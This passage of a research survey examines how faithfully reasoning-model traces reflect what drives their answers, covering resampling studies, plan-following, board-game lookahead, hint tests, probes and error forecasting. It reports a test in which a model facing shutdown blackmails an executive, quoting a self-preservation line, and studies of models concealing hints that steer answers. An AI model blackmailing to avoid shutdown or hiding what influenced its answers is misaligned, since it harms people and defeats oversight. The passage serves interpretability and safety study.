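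importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = KL(p(answer | Tⱼ differs from Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept))

They used this on a test scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem enough to explain the blackmail.

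Without the correction, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. With it, plans such as a proposal to send a threatening email stood out. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared for good after one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are rationalisations and do not drive the decision, but acknowledge that their method can't detect a motive held only in the activations. A plan to make the executive cancel the shutdown serves the model's survival whether or not the model states that aim, so removing the statement doesn't necessarily remove the motive.

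The same researchers found a problem with inserting sentences into a trace, which is how we might test whether an omission about the roadworks caused a wrong answer. In the blackmail scenario, inserting sentences that people had written to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other traces, barely changed how often blackmail happened. They also sampled the model at the same point until it wrote its own sentence with the intended meaning. Some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely.

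If we insert a sentence about the roadworks and the model still recommends the market, it may have ignored text that it would not have written. Sampling until the model mentions the roadworks itself would be a fairer test. The problem may be smaller in mathematics, where handwritten sentences immediately changed the plan in 65% of cases and the model's own sentences did so in 55%.

### Giving a model a different plan

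A model's own plan has another drawback as evidence. The model may write "compare the open routes" because its activations already make it likely to use that method, so it might have used the method even without the sentence. A plan from an outside source avoids this problem because the model's activations had no part in producing it.

St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, ran such a test with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a blank for every token of its response and fills in the blanks over many rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each GSM8K problem, and St Sauver put either this plan or a substitute in LLaDA's prompt.

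| Text added to the prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Claude's plan | 86.9% |
| The same plan, shuffled | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| A plan with altered numbers | 74.5% |
| A plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| A plan with a wrong strategy | 59.3% |

A plan with the wrong strategy reduced accuracy by 16.3 points compared with no plan, so the model clearly followed the plan's strategy. Altered numbers reduced accuracy by 12.4 points compared with Claude's plan, which is more than the whole benefit of having a plan. St Sauver describes the model as robust to wrong numbers because they reduced accuracy by only 1.1 points, but that figure is relative to having no plan.

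Following a plan didn't guarantee success either. St Sauver examined 169 cases in which LLaDA failed with a plan written by Claude, and found none in which it had ignored the plan. In 59% of these cases, the plan was right but LLaDA made a mistake in the mathematics. LLaDA also gained nothing from plans it wrote itself.

This is good evidence that a written plan can direct an answer, but it doesn't show that reasoning models follow the plans they write. LLaDA received a finished plan from a more capable model and could use all of it from the first round. A reasoning model writes its plan as it goes and can abandon it in the next sentence.

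### The cost of resampling and the limits of influence

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts, even though the rollouts that keep one sentence can also serve as those that replace the next. If each rollout is half as long as the original trace on average, analysing a 4,200-token trace means generating about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model while it runs.

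Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer an alternative that needs less compute and generates no new text. They delete one sentence at a time from a finished trace and measure how much the probability the model assigns to each later sentence falls. This takes about one forward pass over the text for each deleted sentence. However, it can't show what the model would have written without that sentence. If we deleted sentence 13 from the 66666 trace, the decimal conversion would still be there, and the model would probably still assign a high probability to the answer "19".

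The amount of compute resampling takes also explains why the evidence is narrow. The main result about plans comes from ten problems and two models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, both trained by imitation. Macar and colleagues tested some much larger models, but mainly in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Nobody has shown that the same kinds of sentences matter most in current frontier models, whose raw traces outside researchers usually can't see or resample.

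Even a perfect measure of how much each sentence influences an answer would not show that the trace reports the answer's true cause. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They collected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied longer and longer portions into prompts without the hint. The more of a trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a sudden rise at any one sentence. The sentences steered the answer, but the text omitted the reason the model had written them.

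A similar pattern appeared when researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. When the model reminded itself that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, it became more likely to say yes, by as much as 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a refusal but had very little effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. By a statistical estimate, about 78% of the effect of changing the name came through differences in which sentences appeared, although the traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

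## When the written plan and the decision come apart

In the résumé experiment, the traces left out something that had affected the decision. A trace can also contain reasoning that the decision doesn't reflect. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from a board game, where researchers could compare what a model wrote about each possible move with the move it then made.

### Search trees from a board game

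Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing pieces in any empty cell of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. Psychologists also already had a tested account of how people plan in it.

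Twenty-seven models took part, counting one network at two effort settings as two models. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces in 1,092 games. Two of the 14 are instruct models.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered playing, the second holds the opponent's replies, and later levels continue to alternate between the two players. Breadth is the number of moves at the first level. Depth is the number of levels, so each unit of depth is one move by one player. If the model considers two moves but follows only one of them to the opponent's reply, the tree has a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2.

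To check GPT-5's conversion of the traces into trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first level and 84% at the fourth, but it also added about as many moves as it missed. The trees therefore don't seem to understate how far ahead the models wrote.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across individual models. An earlier study by van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human figure comes from fitting a model to people's moves, while the language model figure counts only moves that appear in the text. A language model might also look ahead in its activations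 without writing it down.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B won more at high effort than at medium effort, presumably because of the extra reasoning, since the network was the same. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). However, broader trees also tended to be deeper, and the two effects are hard to separate with so few models. The individual moves provide much more data.

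### Three ways to get from a tree to a move

Chen and colleagues asked which rule best predicts a model's move from the tree it has just written. All their rules use a value function, h(s), which scores a board position s. It adds up how close each side's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours each side has. The researchers fitted the weights of these features separately for each model. They then compared three ways of computing the value V of a candidate move:

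- The full-tree rule applies h only at the ends of the branches and works backwards. Where the model is to move, V(s) is the highest value among the next positions, and where the opponent is to move, it is the lowest.
- The myopic rule applies h to the position immediately after the candidate move, so V(s) = h(s), and ignores everything below it.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (the highest or lowest value among the next positions, depending on who is to move). At γ = 0 it is the myopic rule, and at γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule.

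Suppose a trace considers two moves. Move A looks worth 3, but the opponent's reply leaves the model at −5. Move B looks worth 2, and the opponent's reply leaves the model at 1. The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and picks A. The full-tree rule compares −5 with 1 and picks B. The discount rule gives A a value of 3(1 − γ) − 5γ = 3 − 8γ and B a value of 2(1 − γ) + γ = 2 − γ. These are equal when γ = 1/7, so the rule picks A when γ is lower and B when it is higher.

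The rules produce probabilities, using

P(sᵢ) = exp(V(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(V(sⱼ))

In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, while the full-tree rule gives it about 0.2%. If a model often plays moves like A, that is therefore strong evidence against the full-tree rule.

### Moves that ignore the written lookahead

Thirteen of the models had enough usable turns for this comparison, and the myopic rule predicted the moves of all thirteen better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the model's move, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the discount rule, the fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search predicted people's moves better.

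The trees still contained useful information. A fourth rule, which ignored the tree and applied h to every legal move, did worse than the rules that used the tree. Knowing which moves a model had considered helped most when it had considered only a few. This evidence suggests that the list of candidates in the trace is useful for predicting these models' moves, but that the lookahead beneath each candidate adds little.

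"Myopic" makes the models sound more short-sighted than the rule implies. The opponent always plays after a model moves, and h counts the opponent's open threes, so a model can avoid leaving an obvious winning move without considering any particular reply. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

The comparison also depends on h reasonably matching how the models judge positions. If h is less accurate for deep positions, the full-tree rule will fit poorly even when a model uses its lookahead. The rule also takes the lowest value among only the replies in the trace, which may not include the opponent's best one. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 15 generic features, chosen without assuming which patterns matter. The myopic rule again fitted all 13 models better and predicted more moves correctly for 12 of them.

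In this version, however, γ was zero for only ten models. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Chen and colleagues treat these values as small, but all three are above 1/7, so the discount rule would switch from A to B in the example. The deeper part of the tree may have had some influence on these models' decisions.

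### Deleting the lookahead

A rule can predict moves well without describing what causes them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and any future moves it discussed. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose again. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise repeat that decision. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

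The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models when the researchers deleted more. The last column shows the results when they made the same deletions in the longest discussion of a move the model had rejected.

| What they deleted | Discussion of the chosen move | Discussion of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs that discuss only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
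| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that discuss only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The text about the chosen move clearly influenced the choice, but nearly all of that influence remained when the lookahead was removed. If lookahead had turned a model against move A, then deleting it and keeping the first impression of A should often have made the model choose A again, but it rarely did (second column).

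The experiment shows that the models didn't need to reread their lookahead, but it can't rule out that the lookahead shaped what they wrote next. A paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may still give a verdict that the model reached by looking ahead, such as "so this is the strongest option", and deleting the lookahead afterwards leaves that verdict in place. Testing for this influence would require resampling the trace from a point before the lookahead, as in the measure of counterfactual importance.

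Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out lookahead but not use it. The network may be unable to pass values back up a tree that is spread over a long text. It may also have learned to discount its own predictions because they become less reliable with each move, in which case ignoring them would be sensible. The study covers only one game and excludes models that hide their raw traces.

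### Noticing a loop and staying in it

Models can also write a correct diagnosis of what is going wrong and then carry on as before. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game in which they start at one Wikipedia page and have to reach another by following links. At each step, the model gets the name of the current page, the target, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links, and it picks a link to follow. It has 30 steps, and the shortest route in the hard games takes seven or eight. The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed 96% of the easy games but only 29% of the hard ones.

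The researchers read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them successful. The plans were mostly sensible. As people often do, the models explicitly aimed for a broad, well-connected page first, Gemini in 72% of these games and Claude in 94%. But both models returned to pages they had already visited in more than 60% of the games, and in nearly all of those games they wrote that they were repeating themselves. They often then kept alternating between neighbouring pages until they ran out of steps.

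In one game, Gemini spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari while looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas. In another, it chose "Athens" from the "Parthenon" page at step 9 and again at step 15, for nearly the same reasons. Back on that page at step 26, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop around Athens, chose "Ephesus" instead and went on to win. A reader couldn't have predicted how a game would turn out from the remark about the loop alone.

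Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games and completed only 10% of those, but it completed every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. On easy games, it recovered from 62% of its loops. Claude revisited a page in 92% of the hard games. Its success rate in those games is 1% in the main text and 12% in the appendix, and only the appendix figure is compatible with its overall score of 18%.

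The set-up may cause part of the problem. The prompt at each step lists the pages visited but not the model's earlier reasoning, so a plan made at step 15 to avoid Athens is missing from the prompt at step 16. Failed games also always last 30 steps, which gives the model more chances to revisit a page and makes loops look more harmful than they are. The evidence that models detected their loops comes from about a dozen games per model.

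### Influences that the trace leaves out

In other experiments, researchers plant an influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with earlier language models that wrote out their steps when asked. They added a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers but was not mentioned in their written steps.

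Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news article about the study, describes the method. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the system. If the hint changed the answer, another model checked whether the trace mentioned it. The score is

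mention rate = (runs where the hint changed the answer and the trace mentions it) / (runs where the hint changed the answer)

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports how often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when the hint had changed their answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Suppose a model is asked which way to walk to a museum and chooses the river route. When "A friend of mine always walks through the park" is added to the question, it chooses the park instead, and its trace justifies that choice without mentioning the friend.

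Later tests produced a much wider range. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted it better than model size did. The average rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

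The two studies used different methods to decide whether a trace mentions a hint, so their results don't show that newer models have largely solved the problem. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance.

Young also ran a keyword search on the traces and final answers, and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

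Young's review of other work includes two results about reasoning training. Feng and colleagues found that three reasoning models mentioned hints substantially more often than comparable models without reasoning training, although they tested only hints about the user's opinion. The comparison models were presumably asked to write out their steps, since a model that answers directly has nowhere to mention a hint. But the Anthropic team found that when reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more and mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

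Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles and found that the model acknowledged harmful hints in its traces 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and has to be discussed, while a helpful one fits in unnoticed. If so, the mention rate partly measures how much hints disrupt the working, and the model may mention hints least often when they are easiest to incorporate.

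### Answers that probes can read early

In a hint test, the trace may be an argument for an answer that the model had more or less settled on already. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing without hints, in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It used three methods to find out how early in a trace the final answer could be known: reading the answer from the activations with probes, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and having a monitor try to identify the answer from the text written so far.

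On easy questions from the MMLU collection, which mostly test recall, probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could. The model kept writing as though the question were open. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They found much more evidence of genuine reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps.

They then used the probes to stop the reasoning early, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The saving matters for interpretation because a probe can read information that the model never uses, as happened with rhymes. If a model is about as accurate without most of the trace, the missing part can't have contributed much to accuracy. So on easy questions, most of the trace was closer to a justification of the answer than to the reasoning that produced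 it, even though it came before the answer.

The study also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. This is some evidence against treating such phrases as mere style. But the finding is about whole responses, so it doesn't establish that the shift came at the "aha". It also doesn't mean that most shifts are visible in the text.

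### Traces that belong to a different maze

All these experiments test whether the decision follows the trace, on the assumption that the trace's text means roughly what it appears to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trace needs to relate to the problem at all. Natural language is too ambiguous to settle this, so they trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces that a program could check.

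The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of the trace records a cell that the algorithm has added to the list or finished with, along with its g and h values. A program can replay these lines to detect any illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

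The researchers trained one network on mazes with their correct traces and paths. A second got the same mazes and correct paths, but each trace came from a different maze. A third got only the mazes and paths. The table gives the percentage of mazes each network solved after training on one type of maze.

| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
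| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Training on the swapped, irrelevant traces worked as well as training on the correct ones, even though none of the traces the resulting network produced was valid for its maze. When training and testing used a more open type of maze, the network trained on irrelevant traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces. Mixing the two kinds of trace lowered accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their correctness.

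Even the network trained on correct traces sometimes solved mazes without producing a valid trace. Among the easier mazes it solved, 93.2% of the traces were valid, compared with 51.8% among the hardest. After reinforcement learning on correct paths, the network trained on open mazes with correct traces became more accurate on open mazes, rising from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the other network, validity hardly changed on the type of maze it was trained on.

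Text about the wrong maze may help so much because the extra forward passes let the network work on the real maze in its activations, whatever the tokens are. The swapped traces also still follow the general rules of mazes, so the network may learn something from them about grids and neighbouring cells. In either case, the text would not show the computation that produced the path.

These networks were trained only on mazes, using data that deliberately paired problems with unrelated traces. The result therefore shows that the written plan and the decision can diverge, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. In other models, the content of the text has clearly mattered, as LLaDA's results with wrong plans and the deletions in four-in-a-row both showed.

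### Whether to read traces as thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the maze researchers, take these results as a reason to stop treating traces as a record of thinking. They argue that a trace doesn't have to make sense to a reader, because training rewards the answer, and that a model that has learned from human writing will produce text that resembles human working whether or not it computes that way. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that a passage may happen to make sense to a reader, and they don't object to research on how the text helps the model itself.

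Some researchers dispute the common assumption that a long trace is a sign of hard thinking. When they gave a network trained on complex mazes an empty grid, where the path is obvious, it often wrote an extremely long trace and sometimes ran out of space. They argue that dividing the final reward equally among the tokens gives a model an incentive to write more of them, which would explain longer traces without any improvement in reasoning.

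Kambhampati and colleagues' practical worry is that traces create false trust. In an experiment with people who couldn't check the answers themselves, those shown a trace or a summary of it were more likely to believe the answer, whether right or wrong, than those shown the answer alone. In another study, DeepSeek-R1's traces were the best material for training a smaller model, but readers rated them the least interpretable and predictable. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution.

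The main reply is that the hint tests and easy questions cover the cases where a trace matters least. A model doesn't need written steps to copy a hinted option, as *Reasoning for No Reason* also points out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Emmons and colleagues both argued in 2025 that when a task does need written steps, much of the computation must happen in the trace. This follows from the argument about serial computation, since a model has to use the text to reach a result that it can't reach in one forward pass. The difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond fits this argument well, as does Yu and colleagues' finding that traces reliably became more informative where writing them helped most.

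This reply needs care because, in the maze results, writing a trace raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% even though the text held nothing about the maze in question. By an ordinary test the network needed its trace, but a large gain over direct answering isn't enough to show that the content matters. A better test would compare the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. Irrelevant tokens give a network more room to compute in parallel, but they don't let it feed one written result into the next step, so they shouldn't help with a long chain of dependent steps.

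In four-in-a-row, the models could apparently choose a reasonable move without writing out the steps, so the argument from necessity didn't apply. A reader could not have known this from the text. The models did write some steps, and looking several moves ahead is the kind of task that written steps ought to help with.

The reply also applies only to the computation that a task requires. Choosing the park because a friend likes it takes no arithmetic, so a trace could contain every sum needed to compare the routes and still omit the reason for the recommendation.

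## Predicting errors from the task, from repeated runs and from the trace

A trace can help an observer predict an error even when it omits the reason for the error. An observer can also predict some errors without the trace, from what the question asks for or from the model's previous answers to the same question.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues proposed predicting a language model's errors from what its training rewards, which is mainly predicting the next word. They expected a model to do better when the correct answer is probable text and when the task often appears on the internet, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same steps whatever the words are, but the models they tested did it better when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

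The same researchers repeated some of the tests on the preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% of those in the least probable. Its accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer in the other three tasks, which included decoding Pig Latin and reversing lists. In all four tasks, it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

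The experiments paired common tasks with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did much worse on the rare variants of at least some tasks, whereas o1 did about equally well on both. But o1's scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference. When every word in a list began with the same letter, which makes sorting harder, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at decoding a cipher with the common shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12, except when the messages were highly probable.

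Token counts sometimes showed a difference that accuracy did not. o1 got 100% of the common acronyms right and 99.9% of the rare ones, but it used far more tokens on the rare ones.

The follow-up takes its scores for earlier models from the 2023 paper and doesn't state whether those models answered directly or wrote steps on request, so we can't credit the whole improvement to reasoning training. The results are better evidence that both patterns remain after reasoning training. The researchers suggest two explanations. A model that writes by predicting text will tend to produce probable text in its reasoning as well as in its answers. And if o1 compares several lines of reasoning, it may select those that end in a plausible-looking answer more often.

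o1-preview showed the same sensitivity, solving far fewer disguised PlanBench problems than ordinary ones. The sensitivity seems weaker in at least one newer model. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, replacing names with random strings reduced the number of planning tasks solved far less for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for GPT-5.

A forecaster can use these patterns to predict which group of questions will have more errors, but not which individual questions the model will get wrong. Output probability is also hard to use in advance, because calculating it requires the correct answer. But we often know what kind of answer to expect. For example, we can expect fewer errors when the model decodes a message in plain English than when it decodes a random password.

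### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales to forecast whether a model will answer it correctly. The scales start at 0 and have no upper limit. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains (its volume), both of which make a question harder without demanding more ability. A question with ten simple additions scores higher for volume than a question with one, but no higher for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The scale for unusual questions partly overlaps with McCoy and colleagues' notion of rare tasks.

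A language model applied these ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and gave each model an ability score on every scale, defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would predict failure, because the question demands 4 on the second ability and the model scores only 2.

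The forecasts come from a small classifier, called an assessor, trained separately for each model. It converts a question's 19 numbers into a probability of success. AUROC measures the assessor's quality as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The first four models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, tasks left out of training |
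|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 |
| o1-mini | 77.0% | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 35.3% | 0.781 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 |

The forecasts are useful for all of these models but slightly worse for the strongest reasoning models than for GPT-4o and Llama. The gap widened when Zhou and colleagues left whole benchmarks out of the assessor's training, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, because o1 failed on so few that the assessor had little to learn from. This suggests that harder questions would improve the forecasts, but reasoning models may also fail for reasons the 19 numbers don't capture.

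The assessors did about as well on familiar tasks as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on the text of the questions, and better on new ones. Each assessor took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the Llama model.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in Nature, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, neither of which is a reasoning model, will answer correctly. Accuracy needs a baseline, because predicting that o1 would answer every question correctly would have been right 84% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem, since a constant forecast scores only 0.5.

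Zhou and colleagues say that the scales explain failures as well as predict them. If a model fails a question that demands level 4 of an ability it has at level 2, the explanation is that the ability was insufficient. This narrows the explanation to a particular demand. But the ability score summarises how often the model failed on similar questions, so it describes a pattern of failure without identifying what goes wrong in the computation or the trace.

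### Bias and variance in repeated runs

A forecast based on the question is the same for every run, yet a model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far a model's errors repeat. They used a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much single answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran it on each question at least 30 times. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

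error-incoherence = (variance summed over all questions) / (error summed over all questions)

It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error comes from scatter.

Suppose two models each answer the museum question wrongly in 60% of runs. Model A always recommends the market when it is wrong. Model B recommends the market half the time and the park half the time. One version of the calculation treats each answer as a list of three numbers, with 1 for the recommended route and 0 for the others. If y is the correct answer, f is the answer in one run and f̄ is the average over all runs, then

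bias² = ‖y − f̄‖² and variance = average of ‖f − f̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of the three differences. For Model A, the average answer is 0.4 for the river, 0.6 for the market and 0 for the park, so bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers over many runs | River 40%, market 60% | River 40%, market 30%, park 30% |
| Error | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.54 |
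| Variance | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.40 | 0.55 |

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two models. But if we learn that Model A has made an error, we know what it recommended, whereas for Model B our guess would be no better than chance. We may also learn something about Model A's other wrong traces by reading one of them, while each of Model B's errors could have a different cause.

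Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the KL divergence, but they found the same overall patterns with the version described here. In some tests, each run also used different example questions in the prompt, so part of the variance comes from the prompt rather than from the random choice of tokens.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The tests covered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them had reasoning on, so the tests compared shorter with longer reasoning and did not include direct answering.

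When Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by the average length of the reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. They also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but about the same accuracy. The same was true on SWE-bench when they counted actions instead of reasoning tokens.

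By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself is therefore unlikely to cause the scattered errors. A run may become unusually long because the model has met a difficulty that it could resolve in several ways, in which case the length would be a sign of scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help by allowing more backtracking and correction, but they did not investigate the mechanism.

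Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

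### What the measure leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways, like industrial accidents, than by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), argues that the experiments don't support this conclusion.

Part of the dispute is about the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English suggests muddled reasoning, something error-incoherence doesn't measure. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it also doesn't measure how often a model fails. In the critique's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would be almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but would hardly ever go wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent.

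One of the researchers accepted much of this in a reply and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The researcher also distinguished it from consistency within a single transcript. A model could make closely related errors throughout one run and quite different ones in the next.

The critique also disputes the claim about size, saying that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The paper's abstract acknowledges that the effect depends on the experiment but stresses the cases where larger models were less coherent. The critique points out that a small network trained to imitate an algorithm may be biased because it can't do the task, so its bias doesn't show that it is pursuing a different goal.

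These objections weaken the conclusions about future systems much more than the finding about length, which, according to the critique, the paper could honestly have reported. That finding is useful for forecasting errors, because a model's earlier mistakes on a question predict its next mistake less well when its reasoning is unusually long.

### When a majority vote helps

If a model's errors differ from run to run, running it several times and taking the most common answer can remove many of them. Researchers call this self-consistency. They also use the agreement rate, the share of runs that give the most common answer, as a measure of confidence.

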